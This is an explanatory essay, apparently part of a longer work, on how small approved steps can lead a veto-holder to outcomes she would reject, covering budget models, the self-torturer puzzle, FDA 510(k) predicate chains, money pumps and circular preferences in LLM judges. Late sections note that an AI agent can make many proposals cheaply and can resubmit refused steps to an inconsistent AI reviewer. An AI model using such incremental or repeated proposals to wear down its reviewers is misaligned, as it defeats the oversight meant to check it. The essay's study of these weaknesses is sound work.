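Now suppose the board asks for $3 million first, planning to ask for more later. She accepts, and $3 million becomes the status quo. From then on she will accept nothing above $5 million, because anything higher is farther from her ideal than what she has. In general, when the status quo is $q$ million, with $q$ below 4, the most the board can get in one offer is $8 - q$ million. Each million she has already approved lowers this maximum by a million. If the board raises its request a million at a time, she approves each budget up to $4 million, her ideal, and then refuses $5 million.

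A cleverer board could choose its steps to land on either side of her ideal, but small steps would still restrict it severely. Suppose no proposal may change the budget by more than $s$ million, where $s$ is at most 8. To get above 4, the board has to jump over it from below and land no farther away than it started. The highest budget it can reach with a myopic voter is therefore

$$4 + \frac{s}{2}.$$

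With steps of at most $1 million, the board's best plan is to work its way up to $3.5 million and then ask for $4.5 million. On a majority committee, a limit on step size slowed the proposer but often didn't stop her. With a single voter, it takes away most of the board's power, because smaller steps leave the final outcome closer to the voter's ideal.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is only that the voter ends up no worse off than she started. When the board gets its $8 million, she is no better off than with no budget at all, and the board has taken the entire gain from the deal. At $7.9 million she gains a little. She would much rather have $4 million, but she cannot propose it, and the board has no reason to.

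The value of the guarantee also depends on the starting state. Romer and Rosenthal applied this point to "zero-base" budgeting, which was then proposed in bills before the US Congress. The idea was to eliminate useless federal programmes by reviewing every programme every five years as if it started from nothing. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen agencies whose programmes most legislators want to keep, because an agency that controls the proposal could make Congress choose between a large budget and none. They argued that as long as agencies control the proposals, a fallback above zero would limit spending on important programmes more effectively.

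A small improvement can also close off a larger one. Suppose the cleaning company wants to cap its liability for damage. It would cut the price by $300 a month to get the cap, but would rather cut it by only $50. The manager prefers either deal to the draft, and prefers the larger cut to the smaller. If she accepts the $50 cut, the company has its cap and no reason to offer the other $250. She would still accept the larger cut, but she has already given up the cap, which might have persuaded the company to offer it.

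Refusing the $50 would help her only if the company then raised its offer. If the company knows that she prefers the small cut to the draft, it can repeat the offer, and she has no way to make it offer more. She has more to gain from refusing if the company is unsure what she will accept.

### When the proposer has to guess

Barack Obama once vetoed a bill and told Congress he would sign a version that dealt with his concerns. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner use this example to introduce a problem in which the veto-holder knows her own ideal point but the proposer does not. The proposer may keep making offers until she accepts one, and both sides prefer to reach a good agreement sooner rather than later.

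A myopic veto-holder gains little from the proposer's uncertainty about her preferences. A school board that didn't know a voter's ideal budget could ask for $12 million, then $11 million, and keep going down until she accepted $8 million. The board would lose only time. A farsighted voter could refuse $8 million too, hoping the board would conclude that she wanted less.

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner work through a case with two possible types of veto-holder. In a numerical example, the status quo is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1. The veto-holder's ideal is 0.4 if she is cautious and 0.6 if she is keen. Both types prefer policies closer to their ideal. A proposer who knew her type would offer 0.8 to the cautious one and 1 to the keen one, and either would accept. But the keen one prefers 0.8 to 1, so she has a reason to pretend to be cautious.

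Starting high and coming down doesn't solve the proposer's problem if the veto-holder is patient. If keen veto-holders accepted 1 straight away, the proposer would conclude from a refusal that he faced a cautious one, and would then offer 0.8. Knowing this, a keen veto-holder refuses 1 and waits for 0.8. Ronald Coase described this difficulty in 1972 for a seller, who can lose bargaining power when buyers expect the price to fall.

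The proposer can do better by starting low, a tactic that Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call *leapfrogging*. He offers slightly less than 0.2. The cautious veto-holder accepts, because this is closer to her ideal than the status quo and she expects the next offer to be 1, which she would refuse. The keen one refuses, because 0.2 and 1 are equally far from her ideal, so she would rather wait for 1 than accept slightly less than 0.2. The proposer learns from her refusal that she is keen, and he can then insist on 1 without any temptation to soften it.

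Suppose there is an 80% chance that she is keen, and the proposer values each policy at its number on the scale. A single offer of 0.8, which either veto-holder would accept, is worth 0.8 to him. A single offer of 1, which only the keen one would accept, is also worth 0.8 on average. Leapfrogging is worth about

$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.84.$$

Ali, Kartik and Kleiner prove that if both sides are patient, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer does approximately this well. So a proposer who has to guess what the veto-holder will accept can do better with a series of offers than with one. The advantage comes from what he learns when she refuses, since the status quo stays at 0 until she accepts something. Neither veto-holder is left worse off than at the status quo. Leapfrogging leaves the cautious one better off than a single offer of 0.8 would, and the keen one worse off.

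The proposer does not always do so well. When the veto-holder's ideal point could lie anywhere in a range, there can also be an equilibrium in which the proposer starts with demanding offers but concedes so quickly that the veto-holder gets roughly her ideal policy, unless that ideal is extreme. In some settings, he would have done better by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner attribute the difference to norms, meaning the expectations both sides bring to the bargaining.

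Unlike the proposer in their model, the manager's assistant can make another proposal after each acceptance, and he learns a little more each time about what she will agree to. He may use this to leave her a smaller share of the gain. But while the five conditions hold, he still cannot lead her to an outcome she considers worse than the draft, because the proof does not depend on what the proposer knows.

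## What if each small loss is let through?

The guarantee for a lone veto-holder assumes that she refuses every change that leaves her worse off, however slightly. Hardly anyone does this. A manager who accepts any increase under $10 a month avoids many tedious arguments, and each increase costs her almost nothing. But a cleaning company that knows this can raise its monthly price by $9 every month. After two years she pays $216 a month more than at the start, an increase she would have refused if the company had asked for it all at once.

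### Differences too small to notice

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave this kind of judgement a mathematical form, the *semiorder*, in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). In his example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He is given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more. He cannot tell any cup from its neighbour, so he is indifferent between them, but he prefers the first cup to the last. Economists had noticed the problem before Luce. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, trace a similar example, about bread and cheese, to a 1939 article by Armstrong.

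Give each option $x$ a value $u(x)$, and let $t$ be the veto-holder's tolerance. She strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$u(x) > u(y) + t,$$

and she is indifferent when the two values differ by $t$ or less. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for any finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when values and a threshold of this kind exist. Luce was thinking of differences that people cannot perceive, but the formula fits equally well a manager who notices a $9 increase and doesn't think it worth a phone call.

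Strict preference is still transitive in a semiorder. If $x$ beats $y$ by more than $t$ and $y$ beats $z$ by more than $t$, then $x$ beats $z$ by more than $2t$. Indifference is not transitive. Suppose $y$ is worse than $x$ by $0.6t$, and $z$ is worse than $y$ by another $0.6t$. She lets both changes pass, but $z$ is worse than $x$ by $1.2t$, so two proposals are enough to bring her to an outcome she would have rejected outright. The proof of the guarantee no longer works because it relied on "at least as good as" being transitive.

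The outcome now depends on what she does when she is indifferent. If she accepts whenever she sees no loss, each step can lower her value by up to $t$. If she accepts only when she sees an overall gain, each accepted step raises her value by more than $t$, so no series of steps can leave her worse off, but she will also reject many small improvements.

### How fast small losses add up

If a veto-holder lets through any loss up to $t$, she can lose up to $n \times t$ over $n$ steps. This reverses the finding that splitting a change into steps weakens the proposer. For example, the voter whose ideal school budget is $4 million and whose district spends nothing if she refuses will accept at most $8 million when she tolerates no loss, and asking in stages only lowers that maximum. If she tolerates a loss of $100,000 per step, the board can get $8.1 million with its first offer and another $100,000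 with each offer after that, so it reaches $10 million in twenty offers. She would have refused $10 million at the outset, because it is $6 million from her ideal and zero is only $4 million away. Her tolerance removes any ceiling on the budget, so a limit on the size of each step, which used to keep the board close to her ideal, now only slows the increase.

Tolerances are often percentages. Suppose an engineering firm approves any design change that keeps at least 98% of the safety margin the product has at that moment. After 50 changes, the margin can be down to

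$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

or about 36% of what it was. It can fall below half at the 35th change. The absolute loss shrinks as the margin does, from 2 points at the first change to about 0.7 at the fiftieth. If the firm instead allowed each change to use up 2% of the *original* margin, 50 changes could leave nothing.

A percentage limit has the opposite effect on a growing harm, because each permitted step is larger than the last. A harm that may rise by 2% a step can reach 2.7 times its starting level after 50 steps and more than 7 times after 100. Human senses work roughly this way. The heavier or brighter something already is, the more it has to increase before people can detect the change, so larger steps can go unnoticed as a harm grows.

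All these figures are worst cases, in which every step goes against the veto-holder. If each of 100 steps were equally likely to raise or lower her value by $t$, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, and the total change would typically be around $10t$ instead of $100t$. Random steps may therefore do little harm, even when a proposer who knows what she overlooks could do a lot by making every step a loss.

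### The self-torturer

Insisting that every change bring a noticeable benefit doesn't always protect a veto-holder. The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes such a case. A man agrees to wear a device that runs an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either stays put or moves up one setting for $10,000, and he may never move back down.

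Every week he is offered a noticeable sum of money for an increase in pain too small to notice, so he seems to have a good reason to move up a setting. But settings that are far apart feel different, and the highest are excruciating. In White's (2017) version of the puzzle, by setting 1,000 he would give back all $10,000,000 to have the device off. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. For example, one more bite of food gives pleasure without visibly changing a person's figure, but a great many bites do change it.

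The self-torturer has advantages that most veto-holders lack. His tastes don't change, he can test in advance exactly what he is agreeing to, and he loses only the payment if he refuses. He can also compare his present setting with zero once a week. So the trouble must lie in what he counts as a loss or in the preferences themselves, which Quinn took to be circular.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, states a principle that would justify moving up every time. Under this principle, it is rational to prefer one option to another if it is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any other. Many people reason this way when they approve things. Budolfson notes the obvious objection that the principle justifies every step of a series whose insignificant effects add up to something terrible.

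### Must some single step matter?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reply to Quinn that the self-torturer's steps are not all harmless. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, set out the reasoning behind this reply in detail. Suppose the wearer tries the settings many times in a jumbled order and describes each one as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. How often she uses each description will differ greatly between the lowest and highest settings, so it must also differ between at least some neighbouring settings. She might call one setting slightly painful 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. She cannot feel this difference on a given day, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more, and she ought to weigh it against the money.

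If going from 0 to 1,000 leaves him worse off overall, and the values of the steps can be added together, then at least one step must do him more harm than good. According to Budolfson, defenders of standard choice theory think about the case as economists think about pollution: the benefits outweigh the harm for the first units but not for later ones, and the optimum is somewhere in between.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k$ payments are together worth $100\sqrt{k}$ units to the self-torturer, because extra money matters less to him as he gets richer, and that each setting adds 4 units of pain. His position at setting $k$ is then worth

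$$100\sqrt{k} - 4k.$$

His net gain is highest at setting 156, where he is 625 units better off than at the start. On this account he should stop there, but moving to 157 makes him only about 0.003 units worse off. The largest loss from any single step, the last one, is only 2.4 units. Together, though, these losses erase his entire gain by setting 625, and at 1,000 he is about 838 units worse off than if he had never put on the device.

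Tenenbaum and Raffman object, among other things, that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, in which case the record of his descriptions on other occasions doesn't measure anything he values. They add that he may never reach an optimum, since whoever pays him can raise the payments to make up for the falling value of money.

They also describe a case in which no step is worse than any other. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. If the chance were one in 10,000, a smoker would have a 63% chance of having started one after 10,000 cigarettes. For someone whose tastes stay the same, standard theory then seems to allow only smoking every cigarette or smoking none. But a person who enjoys a few and then quits seems perfectly sensible. Tenenbaum and Raffman see the same pattern in parents who skip the child's car seat for one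 short trip.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's most telling example is Barry, who has a bad back. His pain already equals the self-torturer's at some setting where the self-torturer should have stopped. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse, and he can trust them not to ask again. He should surely accept. But if the corresponding step is a mistake for the self-torturer because its pain outweighs its payment, it should be a mistake for Barry too. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the mistake in continuing lies in the series rather than in any one step.

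Elson (2016) disagrees in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, arguing that if the self-torturer's case is only another version of the sorites paradox, it gives us no reason to give up standard choice theory. In that paradox, removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The objection has some force, but it does not settle the dispute over Barry. Anyone who thinks Barry should take the money still has to explain why the same trade is acceptable once but not as part of a thousand.

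### Stopping without a verdict on each step

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer begins with *vague projects*, such as writing a book. Finishing a book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is necessary. On any given Sunday afternoon, the writer could read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. The project requires her to work often enough, and it permits her to put the newspaper down even though one more article would do no harm. In the same way, the self-torturer's project of living without much pain permits him to refuse a payment that would be worth taking on its own, and requires him to refuse one before it is too late.

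They contrast him with an amnesiac who forgets each earlier step, thinks his pain comes from an accident and doesn't expect another offer. The amnesiac can reasonably take the money every time, up to the top setting. The self-torturer faces the same choice each week, but he can't reasonably accept every time because he knows the choice is part of a series. A veto-holder who keeps no record of what she has already let through puts herself in the amnesiac's position.

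Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a stopping point and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar view, adding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a sensible planner doesn't revise a plan in a way she can expect to regret. If the self-torturer plans to stop at 25 but goes on simply because he would like another $10,000, he can expect to pass every later stopping point for the same reason.

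Tenenbaum and Raffman reject this. If he plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, he has more money and, as far as he can tell, the same pain, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. He only needs to stop somewhere acceptable. They compare him to someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web, and who usually stops in time without having decided beforehand exactly when. That may be true of people left to themselves, but a veto-holder facing a proposer has less reason to trust her sense of timing, because the proposer can choose when to ask and can improve the offer when she hesitates.

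Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, agrees with Quinn that the self-torturer's circular preferences can be rational. According to Budolfson, Andreou argues in her 2023 book *Choosing Well* that people also sort outcomes into categories, such as terrible and fantastic, whose ranking is not circular. She thinks it is irrational to end up in a lower category when a higher one was available. The self-torturer may stop at any setting in the best category, even though he would prefer the next one.

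### What a veto-holder can act on

The claim that some single step must matter is hard to use because it doesn't identify the step. Keeping a record would help in principle, but in Tenenbaum and Raffman's illustration, the two settings differ by only 0.3 percentage points in how often the wearer chooses each description. She would need to try each setting about 64,000 times to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

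Budolfson doubts that the other advice is much more practical. A person at setting 0 has never lived with severe pain or great wealth, so he cannot know whether the best range is around setting 15 or much higher. Any plan he made then would be little more than a guess, and the advice to stay in the fantastic range doesn't help someone who can't tell when he is in it. Budolfson suggests that the person keep going until he can tell he has passed the best point, and then stop.

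How well this works depends on what he compares his present setting with. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that he notices a difference only when it exceeds 20 units.

| He compares the setting he has reached with | He first notices that he is worse off at setting |
|---|---|
| the previous setting | never |
| the starting state | 635 |
| the best setting so far | 218 |

He loses less than 20 units at any single step, so if he compares each setting with the last, he goes all the way to 1,000. If he compares each setting with the start, he stops after losing everything he gained and slightly more. If he compares it with the best setting he has passed, he loses only about 20 of his 625 units. He is equally poor at noticing differences in all three cases.

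A veto-holder can therefore act without settling the dispute about rationality. She can decide before the first proposal roughly what she would find unacceptable, as Andreou's categories suggest, and compare each proposal with a fixed state. Comparing with the best state so far works only if losses show up while she can still refuse. If they appear months later, she needs to have set at least a rough limit in advance on the total change she will allow.

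### Ninety-five ancestors of a hip implant

A company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States. It can often get this by the *510(k)* route, named after a section of the law, usually without testing the device in patients. It has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, an earlier device that the FDA has already cleared or that was on sale before Congress set up the present system in 1976. Once the FDA clears the new device, another company can use it as a predicate.

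The FDA is thus like a veto-holder with a tolerance. It compares a new device with a similar existing one, the predicate, and allows small differences. Once cleared, the new device can then serve as the predicate for another. The analogy is imperfect because a new device joins its predicate on the market rather than replacing it.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain back from the ASR, a hip system that DePuy made and then recalled in 2010 (Citeline, *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*). The ASR's ancestry included 95 different devices. Many predicates of devices like it had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because of poor results. According to Infection Control Today, a device that its maker has voluntarily withdrawn can still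 serve as a predicate, unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found that the company had misbranded or misrepresented it.

RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues' conclusion that the FDA had cleared a device "that was never shown to be safe and effective". They thought a clinical trial might have revealed the rate of repeat operations, which became evident in the Australian joint registry after nine months and then got sharply worse. The registry found the problem by comparing the ASR with all other conventional total hip replacements, whereas the FDA's clearance had depended on the ASR's similarity to its predicate devices.

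The ASR's ancestry shows that a long series of "close enough" judgements can end in a device that nobody has compared with anything known to be safe. The 95 devices in that ancestry don't form a single line of 95 steps, because a device can have several predicates and borrow a part from each. The count also doesn't show that each generation was slightly worse than the one before. The ASR may have owed most of its trouble to one bad design decision, or to ancestors that were never good.

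No one planned to lead the FDA to the ASR, either. Many firms built these chains over the years, each trying to get its own product cleared. The case is an example of drift, and it shows that a rule of this kind leaves an opening, but it is not evidence that a proposer has used one deliberately. However, each applicant chooses which earlier devices to compare its product with, and a company with a doubtful product has an obvious reason to choose carefully.

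AI devices now reach hospitals by the same route. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined the ancestry of AI-based devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third originated, in the first generation, from devices that used no AI. A company can have good grounds for calling an AI program equivalent to older software that does the same job, but the AI program may make different kinds of errors. The finding shows how different the first and last devices in a chain can be, but it doesn't show that the newer devices are unsafe.

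### What the regulator has changed

The FDA first dealt with the hips themselves. In May 2011 it ordered manufacturers to study patients who already had metal-on-metal implants, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, a stricter route in which a company has to present evidence about the device itself. Rita Redberg, senior author of the ancestry study, had already told her university, UCSF (2013), that even this route doesn't always involve randomised trials, and that high-risk devices should have them.

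The agency has also tried to improve the choice of predicates. In draft guidance from September 2023, it encouraged companies to pick earlier devices that continue to perform as expected, have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use, and have not been recalled over their design. A company can still get a device cleared without following this advice. The advice makes a bad predicate less likely but still lets the point of comparison move.

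A December 2022 change in the law addresses the cause of the problem more directly, but only for modifications planned in advance. A company can now ask the FDA to approve a plan for future modifications along with the device, and then make them without a new application each time. This is useful for AI software, which companies update often. If another company later names that device as its predicate, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally cleared, before any of the planned modifications. A series of planned updates therefore cannot shift the point of comparison, although the next clearance still can.

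## What if the veto-holder's preferences are circular or shift?

If a veto-holder's preferences are circular or change between proposals, she can notice and refuse every loss and still end up with an outcome she would have rejected outright. She prefers each proposal she accepts to the status quo at the time, but no single ranking fits all her choices.

### Better on most counts

Even a sensible-looking rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose the cleaning company offers three contracts, and the manager cares about the price, the notice period and how much damage the cleaners will pay for.

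| Contract | Price per month | Notice | Damage covered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1,800 | 3 months | $5,000 |
| Flexible | $2,000 | 1 month | $10,000 |
| Safe | $1,900 | 6 months | $20,000 |

The manager has no time to work out what a month's notice is worth to her, so she takes whichever contract is better on at least two of price, notice and cover. She therefore picks Flexible over Cheap for its notice and cover, Safe over Flexible for its price and cover, and Cheap over Safe for its price and notice. Her preferences form a majority cycle, with the three criteria in the role of voters.

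If she starts with Cheap, the company can move her to Flexible, then to Safe, then back to Cheap at $1,810. She accepts the last offer because it still beats Safe on price and notice. On each later lap the company adds another $10 to every price, and she makes the same choices. After 100 laps she pays $2,800 a month for the contract she once had for $1,800, and she has approved all 300 proposals. She counts how many terms improve and ignores by how much. If she put a dollar value on each term and compared the totals, her preferences would no longer be circular, because totals can always be ranked.

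The mathematician Kenneth May looked for this pattern in 1954. He asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them chose in a circle, in the direction that "better on two out of three" predicts. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same rule to AI models' test results on exam questions from many subjects. It takes measures three at a time, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and counts one model as better than another if it does better on at least two of them. Circles are widespread when the measures cover both accuracy and efficiency.

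### Can foresight stop a money pump?

Philosophers call a scheme like the cleaning company's a *money pump*, and many use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational. An old reply is that a person who foresees the scheme will refuse to take part.

The reply works against the simplest pump. Suppose the manager knows that the company will make at most three offers, each for a small fee, and will stop for good once she refuses one. She reasons backwards. If she held Safe, she would accept the last offer and return to Cheap. When she holds Flexible, then, accepting Safe would mean ending with Cheap, minus the fees. She prefers Flexible to that, so she would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping Cheap and ending with Flexible. She accepts it, and the pump stops after one trade that she is happy with.

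In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a more persistent money pump, in which the offers continue after a refusal. Suppose the company makes exactly three offers, whatever she answers, and each time offers the contract she prefers to the one she holds.

- With one offer left, she accepts it and moves one place round the circle.
- With two left and Cheap in hand, accepting leads to Safe and refusing leads to Flexible. She prefers Safe, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies wherever she stands, so two offers always move her two places.
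- With three left and Cheap in hand, accepting leads all the way back to Cheap, and refusing leads to Safe. She prefers Cheap to Safe, even after three small fees, so she accepts.

She foresees everything and still pays three fees for the contract she already had. The farsighted committee of three reasoned the same way when it accepted w, the plan all its members liked less than the starting state.

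Critics of this pump point to its use of backward reasoning. The manager has to assume that she would go on choosing rationally, and go on trusting herself to do so, even after a move that her own reasoning rules out. Johan Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answered in 2020 with a simpler pump, and Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends arguments of this kind at length. In terms of the contracts, the manager holds Cheap and knows that the company will make up to three offers, the first of which she accepts being final:

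1. pay a small fee, and the company will leave the contract alone;
2. switch to Safe;
3. switch to Flexible.

She would take the third offer if it came, since she prefers Flexible to Cheap. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to Flexible, and she prefers Safe to Flexible, so she would take the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then lead to Safe, and she prefers Cheap to Safe even after the fee, so she pays the fee at once. Each move she settles on by this reasoning ends the series, so she never has to predict what she would do after a mistake.

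This pump fits a veto-holder because she could keep Cheap for free by refusing three times, and it needs only one approval. A myopic manager would do better. She would refuse the fee, refuse Safe because she prefers Cheap, and accept Flexible, which she prefers to Cheap. The manager with foresight does worse because she correctly predicts her later choices and pays to prevent them.

Some philosophers, notably Edward McClennen, reply that a rational person can settle on a plan and carry it out, even when she would choose differently if she reconsidered at each step. A manager who could do this would resolve to refuse every proposal and keep Cheap. She needs less willpower to resist the original pump, because she can compare each proposal with the starting state as well as the status quo. She then moves from Cheap to Flexible but refuses Safe, because she likes Safe less than Cheap.

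### How often people choose in circles

Psychologists have tried for decades to find out whether people have circular preferences. The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments. In one set of five gambles, the first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize, but to pick the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

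Someone who chooses this way will move from the last gamble to the first in four steps, each raising the prize by 25 cents. Over those steps her average winnings fall from $1.83 to $1.46, and she would prefer to have the last gamble back. Tversky first screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most inclined to choose like this. Most of the eight then produced the circular pattern over many repeated choices. The experiment shows that a proposer who picks both the person and the options can find circles, but it is little evidence of how common they are. This kind of circle comes from ignoring small differences in one respect, so it overlaps with tolerance.

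In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that much of the supposed evidence for circular preferences was compatible with transitive ones. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers have to rely on how often someone chooses each option. If a person's ranking changes from one moment to the next, her most frequent choices can form a circle even though her ranking is consistent at every moment.

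For example, suppose the manager choosing among the three contracts thinks only about price on a third of days, only about notice on another third, and only about cover on the rest. Her ranking is consistent on any one day, but over time she picks Flexible over Cheap, Safe over Flexible, and Cheap over Safe, each on two days out of three.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, set out the test that separates the two explanations. If $P_{AB}$ is the chance that someone chooses A over B, then a changing mixture of consistent rankings requires

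$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

for every three options. The manager only just passes, with $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$. If she followed the circle any more reliably than two times in three on every pair, no mixture of consistent rankings could account for it.

Whether the manager's preferences are unstable or intransitive matters for the theory of rational choice, but the distinction does little to protect her. If her mood on one day doesn't predict her mood on the next, a company that can repeat an offer on another day needs an average of 1.5 tries for each step, or 4.5 tries to take her through all three steps of the circle. She then pays the same extra $10 as she would if her preferences were stable but circular.

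It is harder to keep taking money from people who can see that they are losing it. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu tested this in 1990 with *preference reversals*, in which a person chooses a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but puts a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $6, lets her swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $4. She now has no bet and $2 less than she started with. Chu and Chu made trades like these with people who showed reversals, and found that three transactions were enough to stop the reversals.

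Chu and Chu's participants could easily learn because they lost cash immediately on bets they had just held. The manager would find the company's scheme harder to spot if the offers came months apart and no contract came back in quite the same form. Their result is therefore good evidence that people soon stop trading in an obvious money pump, but weaker evidence about a slow or disguised one.

### Circles in the verdicts of AI judges

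Developers and researchers often use an AI model to judge which of two texts is better, and its verdicts can be circular too. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the answers that other AI models had given to a standard set of instructions. They counted how often the verdicts on three models' answers to the same instruction fit no ranking. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, made a similar count for three judges comparing long answers to questions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a much lower rate for JEV, a model that makes pairwise judgements, in a test of every pair among 80 responses.

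| Judge | Share of non-transitive cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9 to 22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0 to 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| JEV | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |

The rates come from different materials, so small differences between the studies mean little. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce circles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to guessing by this measure. In over 96% of its cases, at least one verdict depended on which answer came first in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive to order, and its circles were most frequent when the three models it compared were about equally good.

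Sensitivity to order does not explain every circle. Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts from both orders, and some circles remained in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts even where swapping the answers changed nothing. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more circles.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as more people were added. If the models had confused only close neighbours in the ranking, that share would have fallen, because most people in a larger pool are far apart in rank. Confusion between similar options therefore does not fully explain the circles either. At a constant share of 1%, a pool of 30 options contains about 41 circular triples, and a pool of 300 contains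 about 44,600, so a proposer with more options to choose from would have far more circles available.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer an explanation close to Regenwetter's. They asked seven models to make the same comparisons many times, including which person a runaway car should hit. One model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, although a single ranking was enough for some models and tasks. Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of people leaves a model with something like a parliament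 of perspectives. If they are right, a proposer could resubmit a step that such a model had refused and hope that it answers from a different perspective.

Some studies find hardly any circular preferences in language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models, including proprietary ones, to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The choices were transitive at or near the maximum possible rate. Reordering the options or adding a clearly worse third one could change how strongly a model favoured an investment, but it changed the model's choice only when the two investments were nearly tied. Song and colleagues gave ten of Meta's Llama models a set of gambles that included Tversky's. Only 11 of their 600 statistical tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and seven of those came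 from one model.

The difference probably comes from the options being compared. A judge can easily combine two numbers the same way every time, but two long answers can differ in a dozen respects, and the judge may weigh different ones in each comparison. A proposed change to a large body of software is more like a long answer than a gamble, so the higher rates seem the better guide to how an AI reviewer would behave. But most of those rates come from small or older models, and the judges were choosing the better of two texts, not deciding whether to allow an action.

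A circle of nearly equal options is also a poor money pump. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the order changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where the model was least sure of its choice, and in almost none where it was more than 95% sure. When a choice is that close, a small fee may be enough to reverse it. A proposer could therefore take only a little on each lap and would need many laps to do serious harm, although an AI agent can make many proposals with little effort.

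### Standards that move

The manager's preferences can also change permanently. If she accepts a year's notice because she has learned that every other cleaning company asks for it, her change of mind is reasonable. A proposer becomes dangerous when his earlier proposals cause the change, because he can then use each approval to prepare her to give the next.

Psychologists have studied one version of this since 1966, when Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published their experiments on the *foot-in-the-door* technique. In one experiment, a researcher asked residents of a Californian town to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Because the requests were assigned at random, more than half of the second group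 must have agreed to something they would have refused if asked directly. A common explanation is that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as the kind of person who helps.

The groups had only about 25 people each, and later studies found a much smaller effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded in a 1983 meta-analysis that the effect was real but small, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or one in the opposite direction. In the meta-analyses of the 1980s, the average correlation between an earlier small request and later agreement was roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If half of all people agree overall, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 57% agree after a small request and 43% without one.

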